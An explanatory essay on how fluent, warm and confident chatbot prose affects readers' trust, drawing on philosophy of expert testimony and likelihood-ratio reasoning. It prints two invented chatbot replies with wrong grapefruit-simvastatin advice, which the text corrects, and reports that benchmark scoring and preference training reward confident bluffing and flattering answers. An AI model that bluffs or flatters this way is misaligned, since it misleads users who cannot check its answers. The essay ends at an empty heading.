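# How fluency and warmth affect trust in what AI systems say

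## AI answers as testimony, and the cues readers go by

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary prose, and many people now ask them about things they cannot check. Research on fluency, warmth and trust studies how the manner of those answers affects whether people believe them, and whether it is any guide to their accuracy. People had to rely on claims they could not check long before computers existed. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone relies on others, from scientists to journalists, for information. They then ask when, and on what basis, people should trust information from an AI system.

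### One wrong answer, written twice

Suppose that someone takes simvastatin, a common cholesterol-lowering drug, every evening, and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to drink grapefruit juice at breakfast. Here is one invented reply:

> There is an interaction between grapefruit juice and simvastatin. Probably OK if they are a few hours apart. The juice should be out of the system by then, I think. Not sure.

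And here is another:

> What a sensible thing to check! Grapefruit juice and simvastatin do interact, but there's no need to give up a breakfast you enjoy. The juice will be out of your system by the evening, so as long as you leave a few hours between the two, you'll be absolutely fine. I'm always happy to help with questions like this.

Both replies give the same wrong advice. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) warns patients that grapefruit can interact with a medicine for up to three days, so drinking the juice in the morning and taking a tablet later in the day does not avoid the problem. Simvastatin is on its list. The juice blocks an enzyme in the small intestine that would otherwise break down part of the dose, and the enzyme stays blocked after the juice is gone. In a trial with ten healthy volunteers, described in the review *Hazardous Interactions Between Food, Herbs,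 and Drugs*, grapefruit juice raised the body's exposure to simvastatin 3.6-fold. Drinking it daily raises the risk of muscle pain and of rhabdomyolysis, the breakdown of muscle tissue. According to another review, *Medicinal importance of grapefruit juice and its interaction with various drugs*, the effect falls to about a tenth of its full size after 24 hours and disappears after three to seven days. A gap of a few hours is therefore too short, but the advice is easy to believe because spacing does work for some other interactions between food and medicine.

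### Testimony, novices and cues

Philosophers call it testimony when someone says that something is so and a hearer takes that as a reason to believe it. A doctor's advice and a stranger's directions to the station are both testimony. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can give it. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues hold that chatbot answers appear to be testimony but are not. The phrase "AI testimony" is still useful for an answer that a reader takes as a reason to believe what it says, whether or not the chatbot believes or asserts anything.

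The person with the juice is a novice, meaning someone who doesn't know enough about the subject to judge whether a claim is true. Being a novice depends on the subject, not on intelligence, so a heart surgeon can be a novice about roof beams. In March 2023 Heersmink asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1815. A reader who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 will catch the error at once, but a novice can't tell from a well-formed sentence that the date in it is wrong.

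Novices therefore go by cues. A cue is any feature of an answer or its source that a reader can use to judge whether the answer is right. A link to the drug's official leaflet is a cue, and so is the chatbot's past record on questions about drugs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman drew up a well-known list of such evidence for judging human experts. Surface cues are features of how an answer is expressed, such as its fluency, confidence, length and friendliness. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes tone, fluency and length as shortcuts people use to judge expertise, especially under time pressure.

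Confidence is hard to classify because a word like "probably" both changes how an answer sounds and weakens the claim. A tone of certainty is a surface cue. A stated figure such as "70% sure" is closer to content, since anyone with enough checked answers can measure its calibration, which is how closely the figure matches the share of answers that turned out right.

"Fluency" can describe either a text or a reader's experience of it. Fluent text is smooth and well-formed, while processing fluency is the reader's feeling of ease, which can come from good prose but also from large type or a familiar subject. A flawless paragraph of pharmacology can be fluent text and still feel difficult to a lay reader. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) explains that psychologists speak of a fluency heuristic when people treat the feeling of ease as a sign of truth.

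Warmth means signs of friendliness and good intent, such as praise, empathy and an informal tone. The second reply about grapefruit has all of these. It also includes "I'm always happy to help", which invites anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to a system. Heersmink and colleagues write that the word "I" encourages this, as do less obvious cues such as the pause before a reply, which can feel like thinking, and the way ChatGPT's words appear one after another, as if someone were typing.

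Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people for ratings. Reliance is acting on the answer, which they measure by what people choose. A person can have one without the other. A patient may find the kind reply entirely convincing and still call the pharmacist. Another may doubt the hesitant reply and drink the juice anyway because it is already poured. Trust and reliance both describe the person, unlike reliability, which is how often the chatbot's answers to a given kind of question are true.

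### How a language model gets its manner

A language model acquires its style in stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The model can then write, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large model that has only been pretrained, given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush's name, followed by disconnected text about senators, executive orders and plant-breeding treaties that reads like a scraped web page.

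Even pretraining teaches a model correct form more reliably than correct facts. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in every document, so the model picks them up almost perfectly. It has little to go on for a stranger's birthday, which follows no pattern, unless the training text repeats it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a rough lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model of the time, for Kalai's birthday in day-and-month format, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, all in the requested format.

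Next, developers train the model on examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it to reply to a question instead of just continuing the text. The stage after that, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has the most influence on the model's manner. People compare two or more answers to the same question and mark which they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer by how much people would like it. They then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

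That score mixes everything the raters responded to. A rater who knows about statins may mark down both replies about grapefruit, while one who doesn't will judge them by what is visible and probably prefer the kind one. Lambert notes that the preferred answer in such data is often only the better of those offered, not the correct one, and that sometimes all of them are wrong. He adds that people who judge quickly can find longer answers more thorough or more trustworthy. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), raters also tend to reward clear structure, so the training selects for it. The polish of chatbot prose seems to come largely from these later stages of training. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after these stages, and one detector of AI writing flagged 9.2% of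 the earlier texts and 98.5% of the later ones.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune models to do well on such tests reward confident bluffing, much as exams reward students for guessing when they don't know the answer.

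Companies also shape a model's manner on purpose. Developers fine-tune models towards chosen traits, which Lambert calls character training. He shows sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of one small model, among others, answering a question about where to buy steroids. They all decline to help, each in its own voice. Users can now make milder adjustments themselves, with controls for warmth and enthusiasm that OpenAI announced in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. On its help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the company says that users who change these settings "keep the same capabilities". The page's sample advice for a job interview opens with "You've got this" when warmth is turned up, and is a plain list of things to prepare when warmth is turned down.

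So developers can change a model's manner without meaning to change its accuracy, but whether accuracy stays the same has to be tested. The later training also covers more than manner. Lambert objects to the idea that it is "just style", and developers also train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result and reward only correct answers. Open-ended advice about juice and tablets is harder to score that way.

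### What a cue is worth

Polished writing may deserve more weight in a person's answer than in a chatbot's. Someone who writes three clear paragraphs about simvastatin has spent time on them and has probably read something first. A person who knows nothing about the drug can fake this, but it takes effort, and most people don't bother. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes the arrival of language models as a shift from costly signals to cheap talk. A model can write smooth paragraphs about anything, and a false one takes no more effort than a true one.

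The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the share of right answers that have a cue divided by the share of wrong answers that have it. To use it, a reader converts their initial belief that an answer is right into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a percentage.

In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks that a certain kind of answer is right 70% of the time. Among human answers of this kind, 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones are polished, so polish is four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. Of 100 human answers, 56 are then right and polished, and 6 are wrong and polished. A reader who sees a polished answer should be about 90% sure it is right, since 56 of the 62 polished answers are. A reader who sees an unpolished answer should be only about 37% sure, since 14 of the 38 unpolished answers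 are right.

Now suppose a chatbot is also right 70% of the time, but 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong answers are polished. The ratio is 1, so a reader who began 70% sure should stay there. Of 1,000 answers, 950 are polished, and 665 of those are right. A reader who relies on habits that worked with people will instead be 90% sure of a polished answer, even though about three in ten are wrong.

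Polished answers can still deserve trust. If the chatbot were right 98% of the time, a reader should be 98% confident in its polished answers, because of its reliability rather than its polish. A ratio can also fall below 1, when a cue is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. If 60% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones were warm (invented figures again), warmth should lower a reader's confidence from 70% to about 64%.

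The ratio also depends on the mix of answers a reader sees. Suppose half come from a strong model, which is right 90% of the time and polished 95% of the time, and half from a weak one, which is right 50% of the time and polished 20% of the time. Within each model, polish is equally common in right and wrong answers, so its ratio is 1. Across the mixture, the ratio is about 2.1, and a polished answer is right 83% of the time, against 70% for all answers, because a polished answer is more likely to come from the strong model. For a user who already knows which model they are talking to, polish gives no further information about whether an answer is right.

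### Two questions about any cue

Experimenters can test whether a cue affects trust by showing people answers that differ only in that cue, as the two grapefruit replies were meant to, and recording how far people believe the answers or act on them. Surveying readers can't show whether the cue is associated with accuracy. To find that out, someone has to collect a large number of a model's answers, check which are true, and count how often the cue appears in the true answers and in the false ones.

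A cue misleads readers if it makes them more likely to believe an answer but is no more common in right answers than in wrong ones. It raises belief in both alike, so it doesn't improve discrimination, which is how much more a person trusts right answers than wrong ones. Readers can also be misled by giving an informative cue too much weight. If a cue is 1.2 times as likely to appear with a right answer as with a wrong one, it should raise a reader's confidence from 70% to only about 74%. A reader who goes to 90% because of it is overconfident by almost as much as if the cue were no evidence at all.

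## How a novice can judge an expert

In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Another doctor could ask medical questions and judge the answers, but someone who knows no medicine needs a different method. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the modern debate to this passage, and philosophers still start from his list of possible methods.

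### Blind trust and the right to believe

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburetor. Experts also accept claims without having the evidence in their own work. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

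Hardwig argues that believing something on an expert's word can still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. Someone who takes simvastatin and has not read the trials on grapefruit juice may have good reason to think that a pharmacist has learned what they found. Hardwig also recognizes that a layperson can do little to check an expert's competence. The right questions might expose the most obvious quacks, but a patient who suspected that his own doctor was incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. He could ask other doctors, but would then be relying on them. If even the best experts disagree, Hardwig concedes, the layperson has no method for choosing between them and must either suspend belief or decide on a basis that isn't rational.

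In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called this kind of trust blind, at first with the qualification "at least partially". Goldman takes the word to imply that a layperson can't be rationally justified in trusting an expert, which is harsher than anything Hardwig wrote in 1985. Goldman considers the hardest case, in which two people who both claim to be experts give a novice opposite answers, and asks whether the novice, while remaining a novice, can have good reason to trust one more than the other.

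Some philosophers think that people need no evidence about a speaker before they believe what they hear. Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept whatever someone presents as true if it is intelligible and there are no stronger reasons against it. In his view, the person doesn't need any experience of how often people are correct. Richard Foley also thinks it is reasonable to let others influence us when we have no special information about their reliability. Both were responding to the worry that nobody has checked enough testimony to infer that it is generally reliable. Goldman is not sure that this worry is justified. Young children mostly hear people talk about things that the child and the speaker can both see, such as a toy under the piano, so they may learn from experience that speakers usually know what they are talking about.

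Goldman leaves that dispute open, because evidence about the speaker matters on either view. In one example, a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears someone call out the make and color of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. When two experts contradict each other, a default right to believe doesn't help, because it supports both of them, so the novice has to find out something about the speakers. Goldman lists five sources of such evidence: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two, the two experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

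### Arguments, and how smoothly people make them

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice can't tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can check it. For most patients, "grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the small intestine" is esoteric, while "the leaflet in the box mentions grapefruit" is exoteric. Some esoteric statements are full of technical terms. Others, such as "the juice will be out of your system by the evening", are easy to understand, but a novice still can't assess them.

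An argument gives a listener what Goldman calls direct justification if the listener has good reason to accept its premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Novices seldom have this kind of justification, because so many of the premises take expertise to assess. They may still gain indirect justification by watching how the experts argue. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence her opponent presents, while the opponent offers none to hers. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but can reason that superior knowledge would explain the pattern and would make the first expert more likely to be right.

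Goldman then considers whether quick, smooth replies are also evidence of expertise. An expert who answers at once may have met the objection before and thought it through. But Goldman calls such signs "far more tenuous", because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also answer smoothly, and their polish is not a true indicator of expertise. Coaching brings the likelihood ratio of a smooth reply closer to 1, and the listener usually can't tell who has been coached.

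Courts face this problem all the time. In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, Brewer imagines that mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and that someone asks a dozen non-mathematicians to hear both sides and decide. He argues that American courts do something disturbingly close to this when they ask juries to choose between scientific witnesses. Jurors who can't judge the science go by credentials, reputation and demeanor instead. Goldman cites Brewer's warning that demeanor is an especially bad guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in ancient Greece, where the sophists taught rhetoric for money, and in adversarial courts today. When a convincing manner earns money, people learn it whether or not they know anything, so it no longer distinguishes those who do. According to Dillon's *Expertise on Trial* (2018),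 Brewer sees no reason to think that a witness's persuasive demeanor has any particular connection with good grounds for the testimony. He concludes that a layperson choosing between sincere experts with roughly equal credentials will do no better, on average, than a coin toss.

The philosopher Edward Craig calls the signs people use to judge whether an informant will tell them the truth "indicator properties". Grundmann argues in *Experts* that a useful indicator must make expertise likely and be something laypeople can observe. Anyone can observe how smoothly someone debates, but a quack may be as smooth as a real expert, or smoother. Correct replies would be excellent evidence of expertise, but only another expert can judge whether they are correct. Grundmann therefore gives performance in debate no substantial weight, while Goldman gives it some.

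Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, describes a fault in argument that novices can detect, which she calls "dialogic irrationality". In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist replies with a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first speaker simply repeats the claim. A novice can see that the objection has gone unanswered without knowing any paleontology. But Anderson adds that if the speaker had said that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have had the form of a rational answer, even though it is false. A novice therefore can't use this test to catch someone who answers objections with relevant falsehoods.

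### How much agreement adds

Goldman shows that the value of asking a second expert depends on how the two experts came to agree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more by asking a follower. Likewise, hearing a rumor from four people is no better than hearing it from one if they all got it from the same place.

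He proves the point with likelihood ratios. Let H be some claim, and let X and Y be two people who believe it. The probability that both believe H is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X does. This holds whether H is true or false, so dividing the first case by the second gives:

ratio for X and Y together = ratio for X alone × P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

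In an example with invented numbers, a pharmacist warns a patient that a certain food interferes with a drug. The pharmacist would give this warning in 80% of cases where it is true and in 20% of cases where it is false, so the ratio is 4. A patient who was 50% sure that the food interferes with the drug should now be 80% sure. The table shows what happens if a second person then gives the same warning.

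| Second person | Agrees if the pharmacist is right | Agrees if the pharmacist is wrong | Ratio for both together | Patient's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good and fully independent | 80% | 20% | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |
| Copies the pharmacist | 100% | 100% | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
| Often follows the pharmacist, but no more often when the pharmacist is right | 80% | 80% | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
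| Usually follows the pharmacist, but catches some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 86% |

If a hundred copies of the pharmacist agreed, the ratio would still be 4. Agreement adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have reached the belief separately, like another eyewitness or a scientist who ran a different experiment. Or the second person may have listened to the first person's reasons and tested them against objections the first had never considered.

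The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts to be independent unless they had evidence otherwise. Goldman thinks this assumption is unsafe, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same person or group. (The same could be true of two chatbots trained on much the same text.) He allows that novices may expect scientists to criticize one another, so near-unanimity among them deserves weight. When opinion is more evenly divided, counting the experts on each side is seldom enough, because the smaller group may be more reliable and its members more independent of one another.

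Agreement also counts for little unless the people who agree know something about the subject. Grundmann points out that this makes the method circular for a novice, who has to identify the experts before counting them. He proposes that novices start with membership of the scientific community. They can know that science, when it works properly, selects for training and talent, rewards critical thinking and encourages open competition. They can therefore treat scientists as experts in a minimal sense and follow the majority view among them. They should stop if they learn that the process has broken down, as it did for race theory in Nazi Germany.

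### Credentials and interests

Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, because universities and professional bodies certify people who have mastered what their examiners consider the basic methods and facts. In *Experts*, Eder and Brössel think this undervalues higher credentials. They argue that earning a doctorate takes new evidence or arguments that persuade other experts, not just agreement with the examiners.

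Anderson uses credentials to rank people on a scale with eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by science graduates and then scientists from other fields. The top three levels are for active researchers in the field, researchers whose work other experts build on, and leaders of the field. She thinks the weight of a person's testimony rises most steeply across these three. A layperson can usually place someone on the scale with a web search. Dillon reports two difficulties that Brewer raises about credentials: a novice needs to know which institutions' credentials to trust, and opposing witnesses often have equally good ones.

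Information about an expert's interests is often among the easiest for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A company-funded study may therefore be weak evidence. Suppose that both groups studied similar drugs and that the nonprofit studies were right, so that 38 of every 100 drugs deserved an unfavorable conclusion. The company-funded studies then identified at most 5 of those 38. A reader who was 62% sure that a drug was good should become only about 65% sure after learning that a company-funded study had not reached an unfavorable conclusion about it.

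Bias can also affect a whole field, as when researchers competing for funding habitually exaggerate the strength of their results. Novices find this much harder to detect, and it makes agreement within the field less valuable as evidence. Anderson adds some signs of dishonesty that laypeople can sometimes find themselves, such as faked data, quotations taken out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents' arguments. Signs of bias or dishonesty are reasons for distrust, but their absence doesn't show expertise, because, as Grundmann notes, a person can be honest and impartial without being an expert.

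### Track records and the eclipse

Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice who could check the expert's answers when they were given would hardly need the expert, but some answers become checkable later. In Goldman's terms, the same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is a prediction of an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but on the day, anyone in the streets of Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is.

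A novice can note what someone predicts and later check whether it was right. If the person is repeatedly right about things that nobody else could have known at the time, the novice can infer that they have special knowledge, without knowing how it works. A novice can check repairs in the same way. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with an air conditioner can still tell whether it runs after the technician's visit. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands. Experts who have proved themselves can then train new experts and vouch for existing ones, so checking a few can give the novice reason to trust many others.

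This method has limits, some of which Goldman sets out himself. A juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate how often each witness has been right before. Grundmann objects that experts in history, mathematics and much of biology don't make predictions whose outcomes anyone can wait to see, and that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople can't follow the results. Eder and Brössel answer that one can also keep track of other achievements, such as finding new data and proving theorems, but they accept that laypeople struggle to judge these in some fields.

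Even in everyday matters, a good outcome can be hard to interpret. Levy (2024) notes in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that if new brake pads work well, the mechanic is probably competent at fitting them, but the owner still doesn't know whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a patient on simvastatin who drinks the juice may well come to no harm, so feeling fine afterwards is weak evidence that the advice was good.

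### Does using the criteria already take expertise?

Anderson holds that anyone with a high school education and web access can judge whether scientists are competent, honest and responsive to criticism, and whether the trustworthy ones agree. To check for agreement, she recommends reviews of the published research, surveys of experts and statements by leading scientific bodies. She thinks laypeople should suspend judgment until there is a consensus.

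Anderson tests this on climate change, using only the first few results of a simple Google search and the prominent links from them. Through Wikipedia, she soon finds a survey of climate research in which 75% of the papers endorsed or assumed that humans are warming the planet, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Many Americans doubted it anyway. She attributes this to irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with their values. She thinks people are able to judge experts but are often not inclined to do so.

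Levy doubts that novices can judge experts. He accepts that Goldman's and Anderson's criteria are the right ones and that people already use them, but he argues that using them well in a lasting dispute takes expertise. We should expect well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who aren't skilled debaters themselves. Credentials don't settle the matter, since the climate skeptics' allies included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. If a novice points to the skeptics' financial interests, the skeptics reply that climate scientists depend on grants, and if the novice points to the consensus, they call it groupthink.

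To answer that last charge, the novice would have to judge whether the scientists are independent enough. All scientists depend heavily on one another, and a biologist may rely on the theory of evolution without any special expertise in it. Only someone who knows a field well can tell how much reliance is normal and how much is too much. A novice may know that the two probabilities in Goldman's formula matter but have no way to estimate them.

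Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgment outside their own field. A specialist in the evolution of viruses, for example, usually isn't competent to decide whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Levy argues that if such experts are unreliable, novices who try to settle a dispute between experts must be at least as unreliable.

On his account, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Those who trust well-known universities also trust the people these universities employ, and those who trust other institutions do the same. Viewers of Fox News and readers of the *New York Times* both respond sensibly when a source they trust introduces someone as an expert. They end up with different beliefs because they began by trusting different sources, so telling either group to check credentials more carefully would change little.

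Levy's objection is strong against Anderson, who expects the criteria to work in a bitter public controversy. It is weaker against Goldman, who claimed less. Goldman calls his paper exploratory and its outcome "decidedly mixed". He also says that judging experts by their performance in debate is a very delicate matter, and that novices often can't tell how independent the experts are.

The two disagree more clearly about track records. A person in Santa Fe who sees a solar eclipse on the predicted day can know that the astronomers were right without trusting any university or scientific academy. They need only a dependable record that the prediction came first. Levy's argument does not remove this evidence of expertise. He grants that some records are easy for anyone to read, but replies that disputes they could settle tend not to last. That explains why track records are of little use in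 the disputes that remain, but it also implies that they have already helped settle others.

Many questions that novices ask have undisputed answers, such as whether to drink grapefruit juice with simvastatin. A patient who asks a pharmacist about this is extending trust in the profession to one of its members, as Levy describes. This works well as long as the profession deserves that trust.

Levy thinks philosophers have little useful advice for novices in disputes where people deliberately imitate experts. He would rather make the signs people go by a better guide to reliability. He compares this to how governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed ways to vouch for goods and people's credit when societies grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally. Similar measures for information might give reliable news sources a wider reach and make genuine experts easier to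 notice than charlatans. He admits that this would be hard without giving too much power to the governments or companies in charge.

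## Applying these accounts to chatbots

### Is a chatbot's answer testimony?

A patient who takes a pharmacist's word about mixing a drug with grapefruit juice assumes that the pharmacist is knowledgeable and sincere. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), points out that theories of testimony usually require both. Knowledge normally involves belief, and sincerity only makes sense for a speaker whose words could differ from what they believe. Magnus thinks chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so they can't be knowledgeable or sincere in the way testimony requires.

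Responsibility is another obstacle. People who make a claim risk some of their reputation, and others can ask them to defend the claim. The online forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that nobody stands behind a language model's text in this way. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. If they are right, a user needs to know whether a company or a hospital will take responsibility for the chatbot's advice.

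People learn things from machines that talk. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) discusses what the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls "fake testimony", such as an automated voice announcing departure times at an airport. Fricker thinks travelers can reasonably believe the announcement even after learning that no person is speaking, because it still relays knowledge. This defense doesn't cover everything a chatbot produces, since an answer may contain a sentence that nobody has written or checked.

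Freiman and Miller call such outputs quasi-testimony. They accept that machines can assert things under some conditions, but list four ways machines differ from people. Machines aren't playful or imaginative in what they assert, they follow scripts and can't easily switch contexts, they make different kinds of errors, and they have no moral worth. The claims about scripts and playfulness are now out of date, because a chatbot can switch from explaining drug interactions to writing a limerick. The difference in errors still matters to users, because a small mistake in the input can cause a large error in a computer's output. Their experience of human mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to a chatbot's.

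Freiman (2024) later defined "AI-testimony" by three conditions. The content must be a proposition, the machine must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and receiving it must feel like hearing from a person. None of these conditions concerns accuracy, so a user can't tell from the label whether to believe the answer. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, similarly criticizes Freiman's earlier category of "technology-based beliefs" for lacking an account of when such beliefs are justified.

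### Make-believe, instruments and advisers

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from theories on which a chatbot's words are literally meaningless because nobody meant anything by them. He argues that people treat the words as meaningful within a game of make-believe, as children treat the floor as lava. His main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum saw this as delusion, but Mallory compares her to a theatergoer who cries when a character dies.

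Mallory extends the account to pocket calculators, which people treat as if they answered questions. People can trust the results because the marks on the screen reliably match the correct sums. Whether to trust a chatbot likewise depends on how it works and what data went into it, and he leaves that question open.

Some users hold false beliefs about what they are dealing with. Freiman and Miller mention an 86-year-old woman who put "please" and "thank you" in her Google searches because she assumed someone at the company's headquarters handled them. But a person can know exactly what a chatbot is and still overestimate how often it is right. Heersmink and colleagues think users can experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", something between an object and a person, and that this can lead to unwarranted trust.

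Iizuka shifts attention from the machine to the user, who can take an answer at face value, as people usually do with testimony, or interpret it, as people do with instruments. Someone who sees a clock at 1:55:06 concludes that it is about five to two. He also shows how much a user's skill at sorting answers could add. Let *a* be the share of a chatbot's answers that are true, and let *b* be the probability that the user judges an answer correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The share of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is then:

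*ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

If 60% of the answers are true and the user judges 90% of them correctly, about 93% of the answers the user accepts are true. This skill is equivalent to using a cue with a likelihood ratio of 9. A novice who relies on an uninformative cue might do no better than chance, and then only 60% of the accepted answers are true. Iizuka adds that nobody yet knew whether AI systems show signs of falsehood as people do, so the ways people learned to detect falsehood in one another might not work on AI.

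Löschke would judge chatbots as advisers. In a talk on unfinished research, *Credible LLMs* (Löschke, 2025), he distinguishes a trustworthy adviser, who cares about the person asking, from a credible one, who knows the field and aims at the truth. A chatbot can't care or aim at anything in the ordinary sense, so he looks for design features that could serve the same function. On his account, a credible model should give reliable information, be able to tell people things they don't want to hear, and mark the limits of its expertise. It should not nudge people, for example with an emotional tone.

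The friendly reply about grapefruit juice does badly on all three. It steers the reader towards the juice, tells them what they would like to hear and shows no doubt. The hesitant reply does better but gives the same wrong advice. Doing better on Löschke's marks of good conduct therefore doesn't establish the reliability he also requires.

Löschke also thinks that an AI system's answer should only ever be one reason among others for or against a claim, though perhaps a weighty one. Some philosophers hold instead that an expert's word should replace a layperson's own reasons. The difference matters more to a patient who has also read the leaflet in the medicine box than to a novice who has no other information.

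Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests that philosophers should keep the definition of testimony unchanged and treat chatbots as if they were human testifiers, while noting where the comparison fails. A user can do the same by trying the methods that work on people and checking whether the reasons those methods work also apply to chatbots.

### Five ways to judge a source

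Magnus lists five methods that people use to decide whether to believe something they read online: considering the source's authority, judging the style, judging whether the content is plausible, checking the source against what they already know, and comparing sources. He argues that none of them fully works for chatbots.

Readers often believe a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be such an authority, because it has learned only how people talk. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for its truth, and Magnus applies the word to everything a chatbot produces, including true sentences. Telling the chatbot to answer truthfully only adds words to the prompt. Magnus imagines a language model trained on chess games, commentary, and chatter about chess. It might play decently for a while, then make an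 illegal move or offer an anecdote about Bobby Fischer.

Readers can also ask whether the content is plausible, which still exposes some bad answers. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a name that appears in only a handful of papers, including his own. One answer credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The name alone shows that Popper and Lewis are wrong. But Magnus doesn't think plausibility is a reason to believe a chatbot. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible and little is at stake, that may be reason enough to believe it. A chatbot, he argues, doesn't distinguish asserting from guessing, so readers get no warning when an answer is a guess.

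Someone who knows part of a subject can test a source on that part and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. (Magnus calls this "calibration", a different sense from the match between stated confidence and accuracy.) The method works on people because a source's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the thesis directly, it replied that it had no information. When he asked first about inductive risk, a widely discussed argument related to the thesis, it could answer quite well and then produce several often terrible paragraphs about the thesis. The good answer would have encouraged a reader who knew about inductive risk to trust those paragraphs.

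The last method is to believe only what several sources agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. He also sees little reason to include a chatbot if the reader is consulting traditional sources as well.

### Style without knowledge

Style deserves more attention because it is what a novice can judge most easily. Someone who knows little physics can notice that a writer sounds like a physicist and take this as some reason to believe them. To explain why this works, Magnus draws on *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), in which the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a field, while contributory expertise is the ability to do its work. People usually learn a field's language by reading its work and talking to those who do it,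 and they pick up some of the facts along the way. When a person sounds like an expert, that is therefore some evidence that they are one, though some people can talk well about a field they don't understand.

A language model breaks this link, because its training teaches it the language of a field more reliably than the facts. It can write "the effect wears off within a few hours" in the same professional style as "the effect can last for three days". Coaching has a similar effect on human witnesses, as Goldman noted, but a witness has to be coached in one subject at a time.

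Magnus calls a plausible style "no indication" that a chatbot deserves trust, but some link between style and reliability may remain. For example, a model might write slightly less like an expert, and also make more mistakes, on subjects that its training text barely covered.

### What has changed since ChatGPT 3.5

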